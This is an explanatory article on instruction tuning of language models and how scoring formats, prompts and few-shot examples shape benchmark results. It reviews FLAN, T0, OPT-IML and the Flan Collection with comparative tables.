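# Instruction tuning of language models and its effect on capability measurements

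## Base models, tuned models and how a benchmark score is produced

Developers first train a large language model to predict text, using a very large collection of it. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In instruction tuning, they train the base model further on examples that pair an instruction with a good response, so that it answers requests. Instruction tuning takes little computation compared with the first stage, but it can substantially change a model's scores on standard tests. Researchers and companies rely on those scores to compare models and to forecast what later ones will be able to do.

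The measured effect of instruction tuning can depend heavily on the test format. Mistral Small 24B, from the French company Mistral AI, comes in a base version and an instruction-tuned version that share the same first stage of training. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave both versions HellaSwag, a test that describes an everyday scene and offers four ways for it to continue. With the four continuations listed under letters, the base version picked the right letter 25.2% of the time, about what blind guessing would achieve, and the tuned version 86.3%, a difference of 61 points. The researchers also ran the test without the list, recording which continuation each model gave the highest probability. The two versions then scored almost the same, 81.0% for the base version and 80.7% for the tuned one.

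A base model can also score higher than its tuned version. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports 95.4% for the base version of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 91.5% for the tuned version. On the harder Math-500, where each model had twenty attempts at a problem, tuning raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 29.0% to 67.2%. In a test of factual recall, *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) found that a base model scored higher than its tuned version on every type of fact, although the question format also differed, with the base model completing a text and the tuned one replying in a chat. Interpreting these figures requires some knowledge of what each stage of training does and how a test scores a model's output.

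### Pretraining and tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary that often has tens of thousands of entries. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage. The training program runs the model over a huge body of text, mostly from the web, and checks at each position what probability *p* the model gave to the actual next token. The error at that position is −log *p*, which is about 0.69 if *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 if *p* is 0.01. The program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce the average error. The pretraining loss is this average measured on text that the model has not seen in training. The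 computation required grows with the size of the model and the amount of text. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhou et al., 2023) gives the usual approximation, *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens.

This objective does not reward helpful answers as such. A base model given the text "What is the capital of France?" may continue with "Paris", or with "What is the capital of Spain?", since lists of quiz questions are a common kind of text. Both are sensible predictions, and in either case the model may have learned that Paris is the capital of France.

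Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of objective as pretraining, but on different text. Developers pair instructions with responses they consider good and train the model to predict the tokens of each response given its instruction. They can rewrite existing datasets as instructions or use demonstrations that people write for the purpose. Either way, the amount of text is small compared with pretraining. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned the 137-billion-parameter model that became FLAN. They ran 30,000 training steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 250 million tokens, roughly one ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion in the pretraining collection.

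Many developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT. People compare several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model rates highly. The term "post-training" covers all training after pretraining, including instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

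### Benchmarks and prompts

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers and a rule for scoring the model's responses. The most common score is accuracy, the share of questions that the model gets right. The version of HellaSwag that Lee and colleagues used has 10,042 questions. MMLU, perhaps the best-known benchmark for language models, has 14,042 four-option questions on 57 academic and professional subjects, and ARC consists of school science questions in an easy and a challenge set. Developers try to hold out the test questions, meaning that they keep them out of the training data, so that a model cannot score well by memorizing the answers. Researchers who want to know whether tuning generalizes sometimes also hold out a whole kind of task, such as translation, from the tuning data.

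The prompt is the text the model receives. In a zero-shot test it contains only the question, perhaps with an instruction. In a few-shot test the evaluator puts a few solved examples, commonly five, before the question. The examples do not change the model's parameters. They show what sort of text should come next, which matters most for a base model because, as Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, a short prompt alone often leaves the intended task ambiguous. The Mistral base model's score on the lettered version of HellaSwag rose from 25.2% with no solved example to 74.6% with one and 82.0% with ten. The first example probably clarified the task rather than teaching the model how everyday scenes unfold.

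### Three ways to score a question

The oldest of the methods in common use for these models avoids asking for an answer at all. The evaluator takes the question, attaches each candidate answer in turn, and computes how probable the model finds that answer as a continuation. This is rank classification in the cloze format: the candidates never appear together in the prompt, and the most probable one counts as the model's choice. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, who maintain a widely used evaluation program, set out the calculation. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y* made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₘ,

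log P(*y* | *x*) = Σᵢ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁).

Each additional token adds a negative log-probability to an answer's total score, so long answers tend to score lower than short ones. Evaluators therefore often divide the total by the answer's length in tokens or characters.

Besides length, an answer's wording can distort its score. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may well put much of its probability on "bathtub", which is a good answer but is not on the list. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase and gets little probability, so "puddle" can score higher. They propose dividing each answer's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt that omits the question, which measures how much the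 question raised it.

A second method lists the candidates in the prompt, each with a letter, and compares the probabilities of the letters. Because the prompt contains all the options, "none of the above" is a usable answer, which it is not in the cloze format. However, the model has to connect each letter with its option, and weaker base models often cannot. Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an open base model from 2022, on the easy set of ARC and got 72.4% in the cloze format and 26.5% with letters. In *OLMES*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) tracked a 7-billion-parameter base model through pretraining and found that its lettered score on MMLU stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, then rose past its cloze score. A base model can therefore learn the lettered format without a separate tuning stage.

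For strong models, the cloze format understates ability. Gu and colleagues measured the base version of Llama 3 70B at 93.7% with letters and 69.0% in the cloze format on the challenge set of ARC. The better format also depends on the type of question. Averaged over the 22 base and tuned models that Lee and colleagues tested, scores with letters were 23.5 points higher than cloze scores on MMLU but 36.4 points lower on HellaSwag, where the task is to continue a text. Neither format is therefore neutral. The choice of scoring rules can even change the ranking of untuned models. Qian and colleagues scored six small Norwegian base models under two reasonable sets of rules, which differed in format and several other details, and the second ranking was largely the reverse of the first.

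In the third method, the model writes a reply and a program looks for the answer in it, usually with a search pattern such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. This method is the closest to how people use these systems, and the only one available when a company does not disclose its model's probabilities. However, the score then depends on the search pattern. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) shows a reply in which a strict pattern found no answer and a more flexible one found the right answer.

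The share of replies that the scoring program cannot read varies between studies. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) discarded 17% of replies on average because the program could not find an answer or the statement of confidence the prompt also asked for. *ABCD* (2026), which looked only for an answer, reports that about 98% of replies from most of its models kept to the expected format. The loss is probably small for a well-tuned model with a simple request, and larger when the model follows instructions poorly or the prompt asks for more.

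According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), evaluators more often compare probabilities when they test models during pretraining, and normally match the text of the reply after post-training. Published scores for a base model and a tuned model on the same benchmark may therefore come from different procedures, and the benchmark's name doesn't show which one was used.

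### One question, scored three ways

Suppose a base model is given the question "Is a whale a mammal?", to which the right answer is "yes". For the next word, it assigns a probability of 0.25 to "no" and 0.20 to "yes". It also assigns 0.12 to "indeed", 0.10 to "correct" and 0.08 to "true", which all mean yes here. The remaining 0.25 goes to text that doesn't answer the question, such as another quiz question. Across all its wordings, the right answer has a total probability of 0.50, twice that of the wrong answer.

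Rank classification in the cloze format compares only the probabilities of "yes" (0.20) and "no" (0.25), so it marks the model wrong. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, showed that other wordings of the answers cannot cause this kind of error if the probability outside the listed answers is smaller than the gap between the top two. Here the probability outside is 0.55 and the gap is 0.05, so they can. Holtzman's correction might lead to the item being marked right. If the neutral prompt gave "no" a probability of 0.10 and "yes" 0.05, the ratios would be 2.5 for "no" and 4 for "yes", and "yes" would be chosen.

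Now the evaluator lists the options, "A. yes" and "B. no", and compares the probabilities the model gives to the two letters. A model that can use the format might give A 0.60 and B 0.30, the same two-to-one preference as before, and its answer is marked correct. A model that has not connected the letters with the options might give A 0.30 and B 0.32, and similar probabilities on every other question. Its score over a whole test will then be near 50%, regardless of how much it knows about the subject.

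With free generation, the result depends on how the program picks words and how it scores the reply. If it always takes the most probable word, the reply is "no", because the probability of the right answer is split among four words. If it draws words at random in proportion to their probability, a search pattern that accepts only "yes" marks the reply correct 20% of the time, and one that accepts all four words marks it correct 50% of the time.

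Finally, suppose the developers tune the model on thousands of other questions in the test's format, none about whales, with answers that are always exactly "yes" or "no", or the matching letter. The model now rarely produces the stray wordings or the quiz questions, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.64 and "no" 0.32.

| Scoring method | Base model | After tuning on the format |
|---|---|---|
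| Cloze: "yes" against "no" | 0.20 against 0.25, wrong | 0.64 against 0.32, right |
| Letters: A against B | 0.30 against 0.32, wrong | 0.64 against 0.32, right |
| Free reply, most probable word | "no", wrong | "yes", right |
| Free reply at random, only "yes" accepted | right 20% of the time | right 64% of the time |
| Free reply at random, any wording accepted | right 50% of the time | right 64% of the time |

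The right answer was twice as likely as the wrong one both before and after tuning. Accuracy doesn't reflect this because each question gets either a full mark or none. In the cloze test, if the base model's probability for "yes" had risen from 0.20 to 0.24, it would still have received no mark, while a further rise to 0.26 would have given it the full mark.

Because there are many ways of saying yes, Wei and colleagues added a list of the permitted answers to the classification questions in their tuning data. In zero-shot MMLU experiments by Wiegreffe and colleagues, including such a list in the prompt raised the average share of probability on the permitted answers from about 0% to 67%, even with the question itself left out. But two of the three base models they tested, OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, were most accurate when the prompt did not list the answers.

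### What a score mixes

The whale example shows three separate reasons for a low mark. The first is the model's knowledge. The 0.25 on "no" reflects doubt about whales, and a model that knew more biology would put less there. The second is whether the model understands what the prompt asks for. The 0.25 on further quiz questions has nothing to do with biology, and a solved example or a clear instruction could remove most of it. The third is whether the scorer recognizes the answer. The 0.30 on "indeed", "correct" and "true" went to right answers, but a strict scorer gives them no credit.

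People who quote a benchmark score usually mean it as a measure of what the model has learned, but the score rises when any of the three improves. The three are also harder to separate in practice than in the example. Matching a letter to an option depends partly on understanding the request and partly on a skill that the model has to acquire. On a hard mathematics problem, the habit of writing out the steps may determine whether the model reaches the answer.

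Instruction tuning affects all three. Its examples can contain facts and methods that the model lacked, and they show that a question calls for an answer and what form the answer should take. Mistral Small's near-equal cloze scores on HellaSwag suggest that tuning added little to what the model had learned about everyday scenes, and that most of the 61 points came from its handling of the lettered format. There is no similar second measurement for Math-500, so the two percentages don't show how much of the jump is new mathematical ability.

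## Tuning on task mixtures and the rise in zero-shot scores

In 2021 two research groups tested whether tuning a model on many kinds of task would improve it on kinds it had not been trained on. Wei and colleagues at Google built FLAN. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021) describes T0, a model from BigScience, an open project with about 600 researchers. Both groups used a task mixture, a pool of existing research datasets rewritten as instructions and answers. Both reported higher zero-shot scores than GPT-3's on most of the datasets they compared. GPT-3 was a 175-billion-parameter base model that OpenAI had described the year before.

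### The FLAN recipe

Wei and colleagues collected 62 public datasets and sorted them into twelve clusters by type of task. The clusters included translation, sentiment analysis, and natural language inference, in which the model must decide whether one statement follows from another. An inference dataset typically consists of rows with a premise, a hypothesis and a label. To turn such rows into instructions, the researchers wrote ten templates for each dataset by hand, with fixed wording and gaps for the fields. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for example by asking the model to write a film review instead of classifying one as positive or negative.

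The datasets varied widely in size, and the largest would have dominated the training. The researchers therefore took at most 30,000 examples from each and also capped its weight in the mixture. For a dataset *i* with *n*ᵢ examples, the share of training examples was

shareᵢ = min(*n*ᵢ, 3000) / Σⱼ min(*n*ⱼ, 3000).

A dataset of 30,000 examples thus appeared as often as one of 3,000, and ten times as often as one of 300. For each example, the program picked one of the dataset's templates at random. Tuning the 137-billion-parameter base model, LaMDA-PT, took about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's own chips.

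A model that has practised on one inference dataset may do well on another simply because the two are alike. To rule this out, Wei and colleagues held out whole clusters of tasks. They tested inference on a model tuned without inference data, and translation on a different model tuned without translation data. The published FLAN scores therefore come from a family of models rather than a single one. The researchers also left out closely related tasks, such as paraphrase detection when they tested inference.

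The FLAN paper reported two scores for each dataset: the average over all templates and the score with the template that did best on separate development data. The two scores can be far apart. On CB, an inference dataset with only 56 validation questions, FLAN averaged 64.1% over its templates and scored 83.9% with the best one.

### The T0 recipe

T0 is an encoder-decoder model with 11 billion parameters. Its encoder reads the whole prompt, with every token able to draw on those before and after it, and its decoder then writes the answer. LaMDA-PT and GPT-3 are decoder-only models, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it. T0 started from Google's T5, which was trained mainly to fill in short gaps in web text, a method called masked language modeling. That stage covered a trillion tokens, and another 100 billion tokens of next-token prediction followed.

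Webson and colleagues put out a public call for templates, and 36 people from 24 institutions contributed. The main rule was that a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task should understand the prompt. The organizers also encouraged variety. For example, one template for paraphrase detection is written as if by a Quora administrator who wants to know whether two posts are duplicates and can be merged. The collection grew to 2,073 templates for 177 datasets.

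The main T0 model trained on 39 datasets, with about eight templates each. The mixture contained nothing from four types of task:

- natural language inference;
- coreference resolution, or working out what a pronoun refers to;
- sentence completion;
- word sense disambiguation, or deciding whether a word means the same in two sentences.

Webson and colleagues tested a single model on all four, whereas Wei and colleagues tuned a new one for each test. Webson and colleagues also reported the median accuracy over all the prompts for a dataset instead of choosing prompts by their results. They used rank classification without correcting for answer length.

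### Gains and failures on held-out tasks

With the template that did best on development data, FLAN scored higher than zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Its gains over its base model, LaMDA-PT, were often large, even when averaged over templates. The score rose from 41.8% to 77.4% on OpenBookQA, which tests elementary science, and from 21.9% to 66.5% on TriviaQA. Translation from French to English rose from 7.2 to 35.5 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. But LaMDA-PT reached 34.7 without any tuning when the prompt included five solved examples, so most of the zero-shot gain in translation came from making the task clear.

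T0, which is about a sixteenth the size of GPT-3, matched or exceeded it on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. On RTE, an inference dataset with two possible answers, the median score rose from 51.8% for the untuned T5 model to 81.2% for T0. On StoryCloze, which offers two endings for a short story, it rose from 48.9% to 94.7%. On word sense disambiguation, where guessing gives 50%, it rose only from 50.2% to 57.2%. At least one version of T0 outscored all the untuned comparison models on 13 of the 14 tasks tried from BIG-bench, a community collection of unusual tests.

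Neither recipe helped much on some tasks that consist of continuing a text. Wei and colleagues tested FLAN on seven commonsense and coreference datasets, and it scored higher than its base model on only three. Its average score fell from 57.0% to 56.4% on HellaSwag and from 68.3% to 67.3% on Winogrande, a coreference test. These were also the only two datasets on which T0 scored lower than GPT-3. Wei and colleagues suggest that an instruction is largely redundant when the task is one the model already learned in pretraining.

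Webson and colleagues tested this idea by deleting the instructions from T0's HellaSwag prompts. The median score rose from 33.65% to 57.93%, about FLAN's level. The original prompts had therefore understated T0's ability by 24 points. Deleting the instructions made little difference on Winogrande, however, where T0 scored 62.15% without them. StoryCloze doesn't fit the explanation well either, because it is also a continuation task and FLAN raised the score there from 79.5% to 92.2%.

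### Clusters, templates and instructions

Both groups varied one part of their training method at a time to see which parts mattered. Wei and colleagues held out inference, commonsense reasoning and questions answered from memory, and tuned models on between one and seven of the remaining clusters. The average score on the held-out tasks rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off at seven. They added the clusters in a fixed order, from most datasets to fewest, so the experiment doesn't show which clusters helped most. Using four datasets per cluster rather than one raised the average by almost 10%.

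The number of templates had little effect on FLAN's zero-shot scores. Using ten templates per dataset instead of one made a small difference when each cluster had one dataset, and none when each had four. This surprised Wei and colleagues, who had written ten to keep the model from overfitting to one wording.

Webson and colleagues found a clearer benefit from using more templates. Raising the number from one per dataset to an average of 5.7 improved the median on 8 of the 11 held-out datasets and narrowed the spread between prompts on 7. Adding the reversed tasks, for an average of eight templates, improved the median on 9. Still, nearly three quarters of T0's total gain came with a single template per dataset. The average of the eleven medians is 43.2% for the untuned model, 57.3% with one template per dataset, 60.0% with 5.7 and 62.5% with eight. The two studies therefore disagree less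 than their descriptions suggest.

More training datasets also helped T0, though unevenly. Its median score rose on all five inference tests between 39 and 55 datasets. Webson and colleagues also describe a rise at 49 datasets, but their full results show a drop on three of the five tests. The median on RTE fell from 81.2% to 65.0% at 49 datasets, then rose to 84.8% at 55.

To find out whether the instructions mattered, Wei and colleagues tuned two more versions of FLAN. They tuned one on only the inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation. For the other, they put the name of the task and dataset in front of each input. The table gives the average scores on four held-out clusters, with translation measured in BLEU.

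| Prompts in tuning | Prompts in the test | Inference | Reading comprehension | Questions from memory | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Inputs only | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Dataset names | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Dataset names | Dataset names | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

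Tuning with instructions gave the highest average, by eight points. Part of the 18-point deficit in the second row is probably due to a mismatch, since that model was tuned without instructions but tested with them. The model in the last row had no such mismatch, yet it still scored lower on three of the four clusters. Its high inference score comes largely from CB, which has 56 questions. These results suggest that tuning on many tasks was not enough, and that the model also had to learn to use a description of the task, at least when the test provided one.

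### Which prompts the untuned models received

The size of these gains depends on how the untuned models were tested, which differed between the two groups. Wei and colleagues gave LaMDA-PT the prompts that OpenAI had developed for GPT-3, because they considered natural instructions unsuitable for an untuned model. They gave FLAN its own templates, which listed the permitted answers in classification tasks. The difference between the two scores therefore reflects both the tuning and the change of prompt. The researchers did not adapt GPT-3's prompts to LaMDA-PT, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap.

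Webson and colleagues gave T0 and the untuned T5 model identical prompts, which isolates the effect of tuning, but the untuned model scored close to chance on nearly all of the 11 datasets. On StoryCloze it scored 48.9%, while LaMDA-PT scored 79.5% with GPT-3's prompt. T5 was also poor at continuing text. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, it scored 6.2%, compared with 72.5% for a GPT-3 model of similar size. The GPT-3 model had probably seen many of the passages in training, however. T0's largest gains are therefore measured from scores that are weak evidence of what T5 had learned in pretraining.

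GPT-3's scores raise a similar problem, because OpenAI had published results for only one prompt per dataset. Webson and colleagues ran what was probably the same model on RTE with the ten prompts they had used for T0. The published prompt gave 58.8%, below the 63.5% that OpenAI had reported. The other nine had a median of 52.96%, barely better than guessing. GPT-3's published figures are therefore probably near its best, while T0's are medians over prompts that nobody had selected by their results. This makes T0's 9 out of 11 a conservative result. FLAN's 20 out of 25 comes from comparing a selected template with what was probably also a selected prompt. On two of FLAN's reading tests, DROP and SQuAD v2, GPT-3 also had the advantage of seeing solved questions about the same passage, which OpenAI still counted as zero-shot.

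In *OPT-IML*, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) tuned OPT, Meta's series of open decoder-only models, on about 1,500 tasks and tested the models before and after tuning with several sets of prompts. On StoryCloze, using one prompt of the kind OpenAI had developed for GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model scored 82.9% before tuning and 83.3% after. Averaged over the prompts from the T0 project, the scores were 57.0% and 95.0%. The measured gain from the same tuning was therefore 0.4 or 38 points, depending on the prompts.

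The next table shows six other datasets at the same model size. Each cell gives the untuned model's accuracy, then the tuned model's. The last column compares the better of each model's two scores.

| Dataset | One GPT-3-style prompt | Average over FLAN templates | Better score of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, easy set | 67.0 → 70.8 | 39.4 → 80.5 | 67.0 → 80.5 |
| ARC, challenge set | 44.1 → 50.9 | 31.0 → 61.2 | 44.1 → 61.2 |
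| OpenBookQA | 58.4 → 58.2 | 50.8 → 79.9 | 58.4 → 79.9 |
| BoolQ | 60.1 → 71.4 | 62.1 → 80.7 | 62.1 → 80.7 |
| RTE | 60.3 → 84.8 | 53.8 → 80.9 | 60.3 → 84.8 |
| Winogrande | 73.7 → 73.0 | 57.7 → 62.4 | 73.7 → 73.0 |

On the easy set of ARC, tuning adds 41 points with FLAN's templates and 4 with the other set of prompts. Much of the 41-point gain arises because the untuned model does poorly with FLAN's templates. When each model gets the prompts that suit it better, tuning still adds between 13 and 25 points on five of the datasets, but nothing on Winogrande. On RTE the gain is large with either set of prompts, even though OPT-IML's tuning data contained no inference tasks. The four question-answering datasets are a weaker test of generalization because the tuning mixture included similar datasets.

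Iyer and colleagues conclude that on tasks such as StoryCloze and Winogrande, the benefit of tuning may be that it makes the model less sensitive to wording. This helps anyone who has no time to search for a good prompt, but it differs from raising the best score the model can achieve. An average over many prompts mixes the two effects.

### Larger mixtures

OPT-IML also tested how far the mixture could grow. Iyer and colleagues merged eight existing collections into one of 1,991 tasks in more than 100 categories, and used 1,545 of them for tuning. Tuning used about 2 billion tokens, or 0.6% of the number used to pretrain OPT. As they increased the number of training tasks from 16 to 1,024, scores rose on tasks the model had not been tuned on and stayed flat on tasks that were in the mixture throughout.

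For the final comparison, they tuned on the entire collection. This raised the 175-billion-parameter model's zero-shot MMLU score from 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, to 49.1%. The 30-billion-parameter model rose from 24.2% to 46.3%, 19 points above the untuned 175-billion-parameter model.

Adding data sometimes lowered scores. When Iyer and colleagues made dialogues 0.5% of the mixture, the average zero-shot score fell from 46.0 to 44.8, and the score on detecting stereotypes fell from 58.9 to 51.9. They read the replies and found that the model had become worse at giving answers in the required form, such as a single word. They point out that the lower stereotype score therefore did not mean the model was more biased.

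In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) combined the data behind FLAN and T0 with a third collection, Super-Natural Instructions, and added some reasoning, dialogue and programming tasks, for 1,836 tasks in all. Unlike most earlier comparisons, theirs tuned the same model, a 3-billion-parameter T5, on each collection. They measured zero-shot accuracy on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks.

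| Tuning data | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Super-Natural Instructions | 35.6 | 10.4 |
| FLAN's data from 2021 | 41.4 | 28.1 |
| The T0 project's data | 46.1 | 26.0 |
| Flan Collection | 50.3 | 26.2 |

The choice of tuning data alone changed the MMLU score by almost 15 points, but on BIG-Bench Hard the largest mixture did no better than FLAN's original 62 datasets. The number of tasks also doesn't reliably predict how well a mixture works. Super-Natural Instructions has about 1,600 tasks, far more than either of the 2021 mixtures, and produced the lowest scores. When Longpre and colleagues removed it from an equally weighted mixture, the MMLU score fell by only half a point, from 47.3% to 46.8%. Removing the T0 datasets that FLAN had not used lowered it by 2.6 points.

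Within a collection, MMLU scores rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of tasks doubled. Without the reversed tasks, in which the model receives an answer and must produce the question, the MMLU score fell from 50.3% to 41.7%. Mixing prompts with and without solved examples in the tuning data also improved the zero-shot result.

The 3-billion-parameter T5 tuned on the Flan Collection scored about a point higher on MMLU than the 175-billion-parameter OPT-IML. Longpre and colleagues estimate that about 94% of the tasks in OPT-IML's collection also appear in theirs, so the choice of tasks can hardly explain the difference. They suspect the cause is the greater variety of their templates, but the models also differed in architecture and pretraining. T5 had trained on a trillion tokens and OPT on 180 billion, but because T5 was so much smaller, its pretraining took only about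 a tenth as much compute. After tuning, a model may therefore score higher on a benchmark than one pretrained with more compute.

### The conflict over model scale

Wei and colleagues also tuned smaller versions of their base model, from 422 million parameters up. Tuning improved scores on held-out tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters but lowered them at 8 billion and below. They suggest that learning about 40 tasks may use up a small model's capacity, while a large model has enough left to learn the general skill of following instructions. If so, instruction tuning would help only very large models, and its benefit would appear suddenly as models grow.

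Webson and colleagues, by contrast, reported that tuning helped at 3 billion parameters. Their evidence is limited because their full results list no untuned model of that size, so the comparison is with the untuned 11-billion-parameter T5. The small T0 clearly outscored it on five of the 11 datasets, including RTE (64.1% against 51.8%) and StoryCloze (85.1% against 48.9%). Both models stayed near chance on the other six. Still, a gain over an untuned model almost four times as large is hard to reconcile with a general rule that tuning harms small models.

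They offer two explanations. One is that T0's base was an encoder-decoder pretrained by filling in gaps, which other research had found to be a better preparation for later tuning. *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) provides some support for this. The study pretrained models with six combinations of architecture and objective, most with about 5 billion parameters, on 168 billion tokens each, and then tuned them on T0's data. Before tuning, decoder-only models trained on next-token prediction had the best zero-shot scores. After tuning, the models trained to fill in gaps were ahead. T0's design therefore does have an advantage at this size, but the decoder-only models here only gained less from tuning, whereas Wei and colleagues saw scores fall.

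The other explanation is that T0's templates were longer and more varied than FLAN's. Webson and colleagues' own experiments are evidence against this being the main cause, because the 11-billion-parameter model gained 14 points on average with just one template per dataset.

There is also evidence against the idea of limited capacity. Longpre and colleagues tuned T5 models of five sizes on up to 1,836 tasks, and all but the smallest kept improving on MMLU up to the full number. If a few dozen tasks could fill the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters, much smaller models should have stopped improving well before 1,836 tasks. However, these were again encoder-decoder models.

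For decoder-only models, the evidence is mixed. Iyer and colleagues saw no sign of a threshold, since their models of 30 and 175 billion parameters both gained more than 20 points on FLAN's templates. But 30 billion lies between the sizes at which Wei and colleagues saw harm and benefit, so this result only narrows the range in which a threshold could lie. The 1.3-billion-parameter model, the smallest in Iyer and colleagues' final comparison, is more informative. Tuning raised its zero-shot score on MMLU from 23.5% to 34.9% but lowered its three-shot score on BIG-Bench Hard from 27.9% to 26.5%.

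Differences in starting scores may explain part of the conflict. The untuned T5 scored near chance on most of T0's tests, as did the small OPT model on MMLU, so tuning could hardly lower their scores. A small base model can score well above chance when its prompts resemble its pretraining text, and tuning can then lower its score. No study here compares small models of both designs using the same prompts and mixture, which would be needed to settle the question. The results do show that instruction tuning does not always harm models below 10 billion parameters.

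### Changes in tuning since 2023

All of these scores are now out of date. FLAN's average of 61.7% on the challenge set of ARC is more than 30 points below the lettered score of the Llama 3 70B base model. The tuning data has changed too. Longpre and colleagues had already identified examples written by language models and human feedback on a model's responses as new directions, and developers of 2025 and 2026 models commonly use both. They tune on conversations and worked solutions, many of them generated by other models and then filtered. They then use reinforcement learning to reward answers that people or other models prefer, and solutions to mathematics and programming problems that a program can check. Converted research datasets like those used for FLAN and T0 now play a much smaller part.

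## How tuning changes few-shot scores

Solved examples in a prompt partly substitute for instruction tuning, since both show a base model the task and the form of the answer. A tuned model can already follow most requests, so examples help it less. The score gap between the base and tuned models should therefore shrink as the prompt includes more examples. Any remaining gap reflects other changes from tuning, which can raise or lower scores.

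### The gap with and without examples

In a few-shot test of FLAN, Wei and colleagues put up to 16 solved examples before each question, as many as fit into about 960 tokens, and repeated the instruction with each one. They drew the examples at random from the dataset's training questions. For this experiment, the tuning data also contained prompts with examples, though never from the held-out tasks. The untuned model, LaMDA-PT, received up to ten examples, again in GPT-3's prompts.

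The table compares the two models with and without examples. FLAN's scores are averages over its templates. In WebNLG, the model turns a list of facts into sentences, and the score measures word overlap with sentences that people wrote.

| Test | Zero-shot, base → FLAN | Gap | Few-shot, base → FLAN | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, six directions (BLEU) | 10.0 → 31.0 | 21.0 | 31.7 → 33.0 | 1.3 |
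| WebNLG (word overlap) | 13.9 → 50.6 | 36.7 | 68.3 → 68.5 | 0.2 |
| TriviaQA, full development set | 18.4 → 55.0 | 36.6 | 55.1 → 57.2 | 2.1 |
| SST-2, sentiment of film reviews | 51.0 → 92.6 | 41.6 | 92.3 → 94.4 | 2.1 |
| SQuAD v2, reading | 11.1 → 40.9 | 29.8 | 34.9 → 40.8 | 5.9 |
| StoryCloze | 79.5 → 92.2 | 12.7 | 83.7 → 93.3 | 9.6 |
| ANLI, first round (inference) | 39.6 → 47.7 | 8.1 | 39.0 → 44.2 | 5.2 |

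On the first four tests, a few examples brought the base model almost to the tuned model's level, so most of the zero-shot gain there was available without tuning. On StoryCloze, three quarters of the gap remained. On MNLI, another inference dataset, FLAN still led by 60.8% to 43.7% when both models had examples. Tuning may have taught the model something about these two tasks that a few examples could not, but GPT-3's prompts may again have understated the base model's ability.

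Few-shot examples also raised FLAN's average score in every cluster of tasks, especially those with long or open-ended answers, such as translation. The effect was less consistent on individual datasets, and on all three rounds of ANLI the examples lowered FLAN's score by two to four points.

Examples also made the wording of the instruction matter less. On CB, a small inference dataset, the standard deviation of FLAN's scores across templates fell from 14.7 points to 4.4, while the average rose from 64.1% to 82.6%. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), which uses its own measure of sensitivity, also reports that sensitivity to the prompt on MMLU dropped substantially with the first example, and that tuned models were less sensitive than their base versions.

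### Tuning on prompts with examples

How well a tuned model uses examples in a prompt depends partly on whether its tuning data included prompts with examples. Longpre and colleagues tuned the 3-billion-parameter T5 on the Flan Collection twice, once with both zero-shot and few-shot prompts and once with only zero-shot prompts. They also tested versions tuned on older collections.

| Tuning data | MMLU, zero-shot | MMLU, few-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, zero-shot | BIG-Bench Hard, few-shot |
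|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan Collection, both kinds of prompt | 50.3 | 52.4 | 26.2 | 39.3 |
| Flan Collection, no few-shot prompts | 47.3 | 38.7 | 27.6 | 30.8 |
| FLAN's data from 2021 | 41.4 | 34.8 | 28.1 | 28.3 |
| The T0 project's data | 46.1 | 34.1 | 26.0 | 30.8 |

The model tuned without few-shot prompts scored almost nine points lower on MMLU when it was given examples. The model tuned on T0's data scored twelve points lower. When the tuning data included prompts with and without examples, giving the model examples raised its MMLU score by two points. A tuned model's poor few-shot score can therefore result from the kind of prompts it was tuned on, even if its base version learned a great deal in pretraining.

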